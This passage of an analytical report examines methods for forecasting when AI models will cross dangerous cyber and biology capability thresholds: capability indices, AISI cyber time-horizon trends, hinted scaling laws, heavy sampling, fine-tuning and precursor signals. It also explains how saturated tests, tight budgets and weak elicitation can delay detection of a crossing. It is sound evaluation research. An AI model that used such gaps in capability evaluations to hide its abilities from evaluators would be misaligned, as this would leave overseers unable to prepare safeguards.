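The Mythos 5 row uses the index of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. On both tests, the cyber score never falls as the index rises. That could happen even if the two abilities were unrelated, since almost everything about AI models improves over time. A better check is to compare models from the same period.

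Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a day after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent. Muse Spark's general index was also well below that of the leading models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and like Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, although both Opus models are months older. GLM-5.2's general index is 152.0, between Opus 4.5's 150.0 and Opus 4.6's 155.0. In these two cases, general ability was a better guide to cyber ability than the release date was.

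There is much less evidence for biology. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warns that other skills may not have sped up in the same way. Exploits are also easy to check automatically, but laboratory work isn't. A biology forecast based on the index could therefore put the crossing too early.

A single number also hides differences in the kind of ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives an example from attempts to put people on the same scale as AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract reasoning puzzles but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can produce both rankings, so the paper uses four. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its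 field. A model trained mainly to write exploits could therefore cross a cyber threshold without a high general index.

### From points to months

Even if the general index tracked a hazard perfectly, most of the error in forecasting a crossing would come from uncertainty about which score marks the threshold, as in the earlier example of a trend and a line.

If scores rise 15 points a year, an error of 3 points in the trend moves the forecast date by 2.4 months. A single recent score can be uncertain by about that much in either direction. For example, the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If experts' estimates of the threshold are off by 10 points, the date moves by 8 months.

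Ten points of doubt is a small amount, slightly more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Fable 5 (June 2026). Experts who had used both could easily disagree about which was closer to the point where a novice could make a weapon.

If the 3-point error in the index forecast and the 10-point error in the threshold are independent, they combine to √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4 points, equivalent to 8.4 months. A perfect forecast of the index would reduce the combined error only to 8 months, while halving the error in the threshold would reduce it to 4.7 months. Better curve-fitting is therefore much less useful than research on what models at a given score enable people to do.

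Even a correct threshold score might not show how much changes when a model reaches it. Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

### Forecasts made for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast of this kind in early 2025. Their general measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to predict the best models' ratings from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the score on each benchmark from the rating.

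They first tested the method on past data from 38 models, predicting later scores from earlier ones. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a method that predicted benchmark scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a general factor calculated from benchmarks cut the error to 8.2, but many of the newest models lacked scores on some of those benchmarks. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

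The researchers then forecast performance on three benchmarks in which models act as agents, using tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains real software repairs, Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench contains AI research engineering tasks, scored so that the expert baseline is 1.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Forecast date for a strong score (95% interval) |
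|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best setup.

On Cybench, progress was faster than the central forecast. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If that means a score of at least 90 percent, models reached that score about eight months before the central forecast date, at the edge of the 95 percent interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had fitted them almost entirely to data from before the shift to reasoning models.

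The SWE-bench forecast shows how much the date can depend on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with the researchers' simple setup and 62.2 percent with the best public setup. The forecast date for reaching 90 percent was January 2028 with the simple setup and March 2026 with the best one, 22 months earlier. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast models would improve could still get the date wrong by almost two years if they misjudged how hard people would work to get the best performance from them.

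The RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would fit it. Pimpale and colleagues had results from only eight models for that benchmark. The wide interval fairly reflects the uncertainty, but a developer could hardly plan safeguards around it.

None of these dates refers to a danger threshold. The researchers chose 90 percent as an arbitrary sign of strong performance. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had crossed its Critical cyber threshold, Cybench scores had been near the maximum for five months, so the benchmark could not have helped date the crossing.

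### A trend for cyberattacks alone

AISI's cyber time horizon trend uses only hacking tasks, so it doesn't depend on a link between general and cyber ability. Each task in AISI's narrow cyber suite requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at an 80 percent success rate, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes.

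In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Leaving out any single model changes the revised estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Suppose a government had wanted to know when the horizon would reach 8 hours, a full working day. That is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, or 4.9 doublings.

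| Doubling time | Forecast date for 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | January 2029 |
| 5.0 months | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | September 2027 |
| 4.1 months | June 2027 |

Leaving out single models changes the date by about four months in all, while three months of new data and analysis changed it by 16 months. The range from 4.1 to 5.0 months therefore greatly understated how wrong the November forecast might be. Leaving models out one at a time can show whether one odd result drives a trend, but not whether the trend will continue.

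Two months later the trend broke again when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both the 8-month and 4.7-month lines. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Other groups have found similar rates of growth. Peters (2025) writes in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that in June 2025 he estimated a doubling time of about 5 months across five benchmarks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

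The horizons are much harder to reconcile. At a 50 percent success rate, Peters put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025. With a doubling time of 5 months, it should have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus put the horizon of two models released that month at roughly three hours, ten times as long. Differences in tasks and token budgets can produce a gap like this even if the models are the same. At one doubling every 5 months, a tenfold increase takes more than 16 months, so the predicted date for crossing a three-hour threshold would differ by that much between the two scales.

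### Mythos Preview on the two trends

Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index to compare a hazard with general ability. It used about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether models can write exploits. In June 2026, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

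Epoch AI's list of general scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 stands in for it here. A straight line fitted to the scores of record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to March 2026 reaches 161.1 on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is only about a month ahead of the line. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April, it was about three months ahead. Three months is probably an overestimate, because Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests and may have been better at other things.

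| Model | General index against its trend | Cyber index against its trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Less than a month behind | About 3 months ahead |
| Mythos Preview | Up to 3 months ahead | About 7 months ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About a month behind | Far ahead |

In the last cyber entry, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps compared with the earlier trend.

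Mythos Preview alone would be weak evidence that cyber ability had risen faster than general ability. Its lead could be as small as 3 months on the cyber index and as large as 3 months on the general index, so the two leads could be equal. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, strengthens the case because it was a large advance in cyber ability but not a record in general ability. Its general index was 161.1, below the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached in April.

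Other analysts disagree about whether Mythos Preview was unusual in general ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reports the writer Ramez Naam's claim that the model broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all developers. On this view, Claude models had moved from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Anthropic's internal version of the index can't settle the disagreement because, according to the notes in *Epoch AI*, it relies mostly on private benchmarks and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

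The apparent divergence could also have come from saturated tests. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time when run without the token cap. Models with a wide range of abilities could complete all six. A model that could reliably complete only 80 percent of tasks that long would have a 26 percent chance of completing all of a random six. Given six successes, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share a model can reliably complete runs from 54 to 100 percent.

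The suite can't show how far above the trend the two models were. Any estimate of a horizon longer than the suite's longest task depends on how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and a model that completes every task gives no information about that. AISI says the same and reports very large upper error bars for both models.

But saturation usually makes a strong model look closer to its rivals than it is. Many of the first comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum, so the models seemed about equal. Some also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic says no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it first tested the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards, and much of the model's lead on the cyber index comes from them.

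The divergence therefore looks real for writing exploits, though its size is uncertain. It is much less clear for finding flaws, a skill for which Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark in June 2026. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. In a later Epoch AI count, July's disclosures were about five times the pre-Mythos record. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to defenders using the model, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

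This matters for OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which requires a model to find flaws as well as exploit them. A model that could exploit any flaw it was given but rarely found new ones would score high on a cyber index made mostly of exploit tests without meeting the threshold.

In this comparison, the hazard trend is better for noticing a jump, but less clearly better for predicting one. Mythos Preview arrived 7 months sooner than the cyber trend implied, so that trend missed the jump. A forecaster who used only the general index would have missed it too, and would have been less likely to notice it afterwards. Epoch AI also scales every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can reveal a sudden jump but can't show whether cyber ability has been growing faster than general ability for years.

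### When evaluators can't afford the hardest tasks

A better calculation might let evaluators notice a crossing on time, even without better tests. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how two ways of estimating ability perform when evaluators run short of money.

The simulated models' time horizon doubles every 7 months, the rate METR's data implied at the time, and evaluators test the models every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold is a horizon of about two weeks. A full evaluation covers tasks that the model passes anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the time. Using METR's records, Bova found that running a model on a task typically costs about twice as much when the task takes a person twice as long.

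The longest tasks therefore use most of the budget. Suppose an evaluation has one task each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and each hour costs $1. The whole set costs $63, and the 32-hour task accounts for just over half. With a quarter of the money, evaluators could afford only the tasks of up to 8 hours. Bova similarly assumes that evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

The first estimator is METR's fitted curve. The second, which is closer to common practice, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels. The simulated evaluators declare a crossing when the estimate reaches the threshold.

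The fitted curve detected the crossing at about the right time even with a much smaller budget. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and often not at all before 2030, because a model earns no points for hard tasks it isn't tested on, so its weighted score stays low however capable it becomes. The fitted curve avoids this problem because it extrapolates from a rising success rate on medium tasks to harder ones.

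The simulation gives the fitted curve an easier job than it would have in practice, because the simulated models' success rates follow exactly that kind of curve, with the same slope for every model. Bova notes that the slopes in METR's real data vary a good deal. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of 8-hour tasks, and evaluators have nothing longer. With the formula for METR's curve, the 50 percent horizon is:

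h = 8 × 9^(1/β)

The horizon is 72 hours if β is 1 and about 310 hours if β is 0.6, the value implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6. The difference is just over two doublings, or about 10 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. If the model passes every task, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest ones, the results set no upper limit on the horizon.

Bova's recommendation to fit a curve is still sound, because it takes evaluators little extra work if they already know how difficult their tasks are. The curve can make up for some missing tasks, as long as the remaining ones include a few that the model fails.

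### After the first crossing

Trends across models become more useful once one model has crossed a threshold. Forecasters then have a dangerous model's actual score and can estimate when other models will reach that score. These estimates matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of testing, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. An earlier internal estimate for open-weight models was 6 to 10 months. If a gap of 4 to 7 months also applied to the ability that OpenAI declared for Astra in September 2026, open-weight models would have it between January and April 2027.

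That range is far narrower than most forecasts of a first crossing, but it may be too early. AISI measured the gap by finding older closed models that GLM-5.2 could match, which came before the jump to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to break the trend, so it is hard to know how long open-weight models will take to match them.

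## Quantities that can be measured before the first success

Until a model crosses a threshold, tests of a dangerous ability may record only failures. Suppose a developer trains models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, gives each one a hundred tries at a hazardous task, and records no successes. These results fit a steep curve that reaches a 50 percent success rate at about three times the largest model's computation, but they also fit a curve that reaches it at 10³⁰ operations. If computing power triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, the crossing is a year away under the first curve and almost 17 years away under the second.

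In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that real forecasts from near-zero scores have been both too high and too low. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would score almost 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent. For another model family, tested on school mathematics problems, the same kind of curve gave a forecast that was 13 points too low.

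The log-likelihood of a correct solution is a smoother measure than the success rate and can rise while every answer is still wrong. But a forecaster can learn how to convert it into a success rate only from models that sometimes succeed. When researchers fitted this conversion using only small models, their forecasts stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from elsewhere fixed the conversion, but a forecaster can't do this when no model has yet crossed the threshold. Even with the fix, errors in the predicted log-likelihood made the forecasts inaccurate.

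### Revealing part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid scores of zero by making the test easier in small steps. They show the model part of a correct solution and let it finish the problem. The hint level, *H*, is the share of the solution they reveal, so at *H* = 0 the test is unchanged. They remove the final answer from the solution, so a model that sees all the rest still has to complete the last step.

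The table shows how this could work on a hypothetical benchmark.

| Training computation | No hint | One third revealed | Two thirds revealed | All revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ operations (forecast) | 50% | – | – | – |

With no hint, the first two models score so close to zero that an ordinary test would barely separate them. In the other columns, ten times as much computation helps exactly as much as revealing another third of the solution, so revealing all of it helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computation. Since the smallest model scores 50 percent with the whole solution revealed, a model with a thousand times its computation should score 50 percent with no hint.

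The researchers fit this exchange between hints and computation with a single curve. If *C* is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, or of the number of parameters where the computation isn't public, the curve is:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

*A* is the highest accuracy that the curve can reach. *B* and *F* together let accuracy stay flat for weak models and rise for stronger ones. Revealing the whole solution has the same effect on accuracy as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in computation, and this ratio is 3 in the table. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers enter that model's *C* and set *H* to zero.

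The experiments used three kinds of hint. Truncation reveals the beginning of the solution, and masking reveals words scattered through it. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it chooses one. Logit mixing adds *H* times the teacher's logits to those of the model being tested, so the teacher's influence grows as *H* rises.

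A hint is useful only if models that all score zero without it score differently with it. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered a test that gives the model the right answer with probability *H*. Every model that scores zero unaided would then score 50 percent at *H* = 0.5, however close it was to solving the problems itself. They prove that such hints can't improve a forecast. In a cyber test, giving the model a finished exploit in half the runs would be just as uninformative, but doing half of the work for it would show whether it could do the rest.

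### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

The best evidence comes from Delphi, a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The researchers trained them with twelve amounts of computation, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10²² operations scored near zero. When shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent.

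The largest model scored 25.9 percent without hints. A hinted law fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's computation, predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. If computing power triples every year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over six years, far longer than the 21 months covered by the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to accuracy. However, the hinted result comes from one test and one training recipe.

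That forecast used logit mixing with a teacher that was given the full solution. The two simpler methods, masking and truncation, were less reliable on their own. When the researchers predicted more than tenfold ahead, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts much too high, so they averaged the two. Weak models often couldn't use the help. Even with the whole solution revealed, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12 percent under truncation.

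The accuracy also depended on training several copies of each model. Across nine sets of data used to fit the law, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged up to three copies at each size, but 10.2 points with one copy. Extra copies of small models add little computation, since three models trained with 10²⁰ operations each use only 0.3 percent as much as one model trained with 10²³.

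Van Adrichem and colleagues report that hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across the model families they tested on GSM8K, AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam. The average of masking and truncation beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. It was off by 3 points on the Qwen2.5 forecast that had been off by 88.

The choice of cases makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be in general. The main results leave out families in which every model scored above zero without hints, where an ordinary curve can be fitted to nonzero scores. They also leave out families in which every model, including the largest, scored zero, because the right forecast is then trivially zero. Those all-zero families would be useful for studying dangerous abilities, since they could show how often the method predicts a success that doesn't come.

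### From exam questions to attacks

Hinting mainly addresses the premise about pass/fail scoring, because it replaces a series of zeros with scores that rise gradually. It also helps when evaluators can run only a few attempts. Among models that all scored below 1 percent on AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five attempts without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hinting on hazardous tasks, but they consider doing so especially worthwhile. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there.

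Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model completes each step half the time. It finishes the attack in about 0.1 percent of runs. A newer model that completes each step 60 percent of the time finishes in about 0.6 percent. Twenty runs of each model would probably show no success for either. If evaluators complete the first seven steps for them, the older model finishes in 12.5 percent of runs and the newer one in 21.6 percent. Twenty runs would then yield two or three successes for the older model and about four for the newer one.

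Evaluators could also find a missing subskill by starting the model at different points. If the model always fails when it has to do step nine but succeeds when it starts at step ten, step nine is the obstacle. This would have helped on AISI's industrial range, where the first Mythos Preview got stuck early. However, the forecast relies on hints and computation substituting smoothly for each other, and they would not if a subskill were missing. Success on the parts could also overstate the model's ability to complete the whole attack, as on RepliBench.

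Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run on an AISI cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000 if the model uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens. At that price, twenty runs from each of ten starting points would cost $600,000 to $1 million per model. The true cost would be lower, because a model that starts near the end has less left to do.

A harder problem is that evaluators need to have a solution before they can reveal part of it. AISI planned the 32 steps of its simulated corporate attack, so it could start a model after any of them. Zero Energy's designers planned no route through it, so evaluators would have had no solution to reveal until a person or a model broke in. In biology, the solution might itself be the instructions that safeguards are supposed to keep secret. It would also describe what the model has to write, while the thresholds concern what a novice can do with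 that text.

The need for a teacher is also an obstacle because no stronger model exists to teach the best one, although a model with the solution in its prompt can fill that role. When van Adrichem and colleagues used teachers from the same family as the models under test, the forecasts were poor. On Qwen2.5, smaller models even outscored larger ones at the same hint level, because they were less confident and deferred to the teacher more often. Hints of the same size therefore didn't help every model equally.

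### Counting the help

Evaluators can count how much help a model needs to finish a task, instead of fixing the hint and measuring success. An expert watches the attempt and steps in only when the model is stuck. If successive models need help with 12, 9 and 6 steps of an attack, the count falls by 3 each generation, even though no model can finish alone. If that trend stayed linear, a model would succeed unaided two generations later. Counting the steps a model completes alone on a range gives a similar trend, but that count stops at the first obstacle, while the count of assisted steps also covers the steps after it.

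A simple count of hints doesn't reflect how much each one helps. Telling a model to check a file for a password helps much less than explaining how to exploit an unknown flaw. Two experts may also disagree about when a model is stuck. If the last few steps are the hardest, the count could fall to 1 and stay there for years.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) found a way to weigh the help, according to van Adrichem and colleagues. In their study of whether models can generate research ideas, a model may ask questions of a guide that knows the answer, and it pays for each reply according to how surprising the reply is. If the model had given the reply a probability *p*, the price in bits is:

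−log₂ p

If the model assigned a reply a one in eight chance of being right, supplying that reply counts as 3 bits of help, and a reply assigned a one in 1,000 chance counts as about 10. A model that needs 10 bits of help in total had roughly a one in 1,000 chance of guessing all the supplied replies itself. A fall in the help needed would then indicate a rise in the success rate that a hundred ordinary runs would probably not reveal.

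Counting the help a model needs best fits the premise about composite abilities, because it shows how many parts of a task the model still lacks. It is also closer than an unaided test to how a person would use a model. But the help an expert gives is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model, because a novice may not know that it is stuck. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology, evaluators would have to count only help that a novice could give.

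### A hundred thousand tries

Running a model on the same problem until it succeeds is a more direct way to measure how close it is to success. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) set a limit of about 100,000 tries per problem. If the model first succeeded on try 40,000, they estimated its success rate at 1 in 40,000. An early success can make the estimate for one problem many times too high, so they averaged over whole tests.

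They found that success rates on several tests followed the law:

P = e^(−c / N^α)

*N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are fitted constants. The equation has the same form as Krajewski's direct law, but Hu and colleagues could fit it to models that an ordinary test would have scored as zero. Suppose the exponent of the success rate halves with each larger model, so that a rate of 10⁻⁵ becomes 10^−2.5, or 0.3 percent, then 5.6 percent and then 24 percent. A test with 100 runs would almost certainly record zero for the first model and probably for the second, and the third would seem to have gained the ability suddenly. Someone who had measured the first two rates could have predicted the third.

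Hu and colleagues used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how a 2.4-billion-parameter model would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent. This forecast was unusually close; a simpler version of the method predicted 6.55 percent, and on a puzzle about identifying films from emoji, the forecast was 0.31 percent and the true rate was 0.26 percent. The forecasts also did not extend far beyond the smaller models, since the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much computation as the next largest.

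The law failed on a set of eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success rose increasingly faster than the law predicted. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded so rarely, even in 100,000 tries, that the researchers lacked some of the data points they needed. They could fit a different curve to the five tasks afterwards, but they had not predicted it.

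They also prove that if every step of a task follows the law, success on the whole task falls behind a forecast made from small models, because the slowest-improving step increasingly holds it back. But if a model has several ways to solve a problem and needs only one, success runs ahead of the forecast once a fast-improving way overtakes the others. They applied this to mechanisms inside the model, and their only evidence for those mechanisms is that the curve fits. The same arithmetic would apply to an attacker with several routes into a network, so a forecast from weak models could predict that models will cross the threshold later than they actually do.

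Heavy sampling addresses the problems of few trials and rare successes more directly than hinting does, and it needs no reference solution. Hu and colleagues tested it on programming, puzzles and learning from examples, none of them hazardous. It is best suited to tasks that a computer can check, such as writing exploits. AISI's narrow cyber tests cost an average of $10 per run, so one success at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cost about $1 million. At $3,000 per run for a full cyber range, it would cost about $300 million. The method is impractical in biology, where each attempt may take a person weeks in a laboratory.

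Even if forecasters can measure rare successes precisely, they must still choose which success rate to track. Among seven weak models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking by average success was almost unrelated to the ranking by success within 50 tries (rank correlation 0.05). Which model is most dangerous might therefore depend on how many tries an attacker's budget allows.

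### Training a weaker model on the task

Developers can also make an ability appear in weaker models by training for it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on problems similar to those in a test allowed weaker models to score above chance. The more fine-tuning data they used, the weaker the models that could do so.

They describe the score as flat until the pre-training loss *L* falls to a turning point *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

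score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

With *D* fine-tuning examples, the turning point is at:

E = k(log D)^α + c

*B* is the score at chance, and *A*, *k*, α and *c* are fitted constants. The researchers measure the turning point with different amounts of fine-tuning data, often down to a few hundred examples. They then extend the second curve to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model will start to improve without fine-tuning.

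Using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, researchers predicted the turning points of larger models on four tests to within 0.1 in loss. For GSM8K and MMLU, a set of exam questions, the predictions worked for models trained with about four times as much computation. For the tests of common sense and grammar, they worked only up to about twice as much. If computing power triples every year, these ranges give roughly 7 to 16 months of warning.

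Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded 0.16 percent of the time. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because no such model existed.

This method also addresses the problem of zero scores under pass/fail grading, but Snell and colleagues did not test it on a hazardous ability. They warn that it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, so the premise about composite abilities still holds. To use the method, a developer would need hundreds of worked examples of the hazardous task, and a successful experiment would produce a model that could perform the task.

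For a dangerous-capability threshold, a model's success after fine-tuning may matter more than a forecast of when models will succeed without it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it. If a few hundred examples are enough to give today's model the ability, an attacker who has them doesn't need to wait for a later model. The model would then cross the threshold under the best elicitation before the predicted turning point.

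### Precursors and the gap behind them

Evaluators more often rely on precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Berti and colleagues describe a related approach in which Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for simpler tasks whose scores correlate strongly with a later ability. In principle, precursors can give warning no matter which of the five premises makes the dangerous ability hard to measure, but the length of the warning depends on the gap between the two abilities.

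Google has used this approach on hazardous abilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at helping with cyberattacks than earlier Gemini models but had not reached Google's first critical level for cyber uplift. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and no model reached the level in the extra tests. The rise in scores therefore gave Google some time to prepare, but it did not show when a model would reach the level.

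Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that developers assume a gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one without establishing it. If the gap is smaller than expected, the dangerous ability can appear before the next round of tests. A third factor could also produce both abilities at the same time, which would leave no warning.

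Error correction could cause the second failure. Suppose evaluators treat a five-step attack as the precursor of a ten-step attack, and plan to raise the alarm when a model succeeds at the short attack in 50 percent of runs. A model that completes each step 70 percent of the time succeeds at the short attack in 17 percent of runs and at the long one in 3 percent. If the next model learns to notice its mistakes and try each step up to three times, its success rates rise to 87 and 76 percent. The evaluators would then raise the alarm only after the long attack had also passed 50 percent.

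Better elicitation can have the same effect without a new model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of memory flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5 percent of the time. With new tools, the same model succeeded in 71 percent of cases on its first attempt, and in all cases when it had several attempts.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that a precursor is useful only if the dangerous ability requires it, because a model might find a way to do harm without the skill evaluators were watching. The paper accepts that some abilities probably come in a predictable order, such as basic programming before complicated code with a hidden back door, but says that nobody can currently prove this rigorously. It recommends that regulators make developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate.

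Their argument is convincing against treating the absence of a precursor as proof of safety, but less so against using precursors as evidence, because a developer can estimate the gap between precursor and capability from past models and allow for error. However, there are few past models, and the gaps can be short. If AISI had taken Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps on the corporate attack as the precursor, it would have had about two months between that model's release and Mythos Preview's first complete run.

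### Measuring the gap inside a training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, directly measured the gap between a precursor and the ability it precedes in very small models. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence the same way it continued before. Its known precursor is a previous-token head, a part of the network that tracks which token came just before the current one.

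Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. When the precursor formed in each model predicted the order in which they acquired it almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived. A strong correlation between a precursor and an ability therefore does not guarantee useful warning.

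To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor raised no alarms in those models. But in a second artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful even without induction, it raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when an alarm required both the precursor and an early change in the model's behaviour.

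The length of the warning changed with the training settings, but it was a fairly constant share of the run. Across 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning signal. Howe set a range around that ratio in advance, and all five runs with a learning rate he hadn't used before fell within it.

The study covers one harmless ability, and Howe says its use on frontier models is not established. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor inside the network. A developer usually has only one run of its largest model, and no matching runs in which the ability could not form. Howe suggests making such runs, for example by removing the training text the ability needs. A single author ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card and kept the advance predictions in his own public repository, so independent replication would be valuable.

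Even if the ratio held for a dangerous ability that appeared on day 90 of a training run, the warning would come only around day 76. Two weeks could be enough to pause the run or tighten security around the model, but a government that needed a year to prepare would have to start long before the run began.
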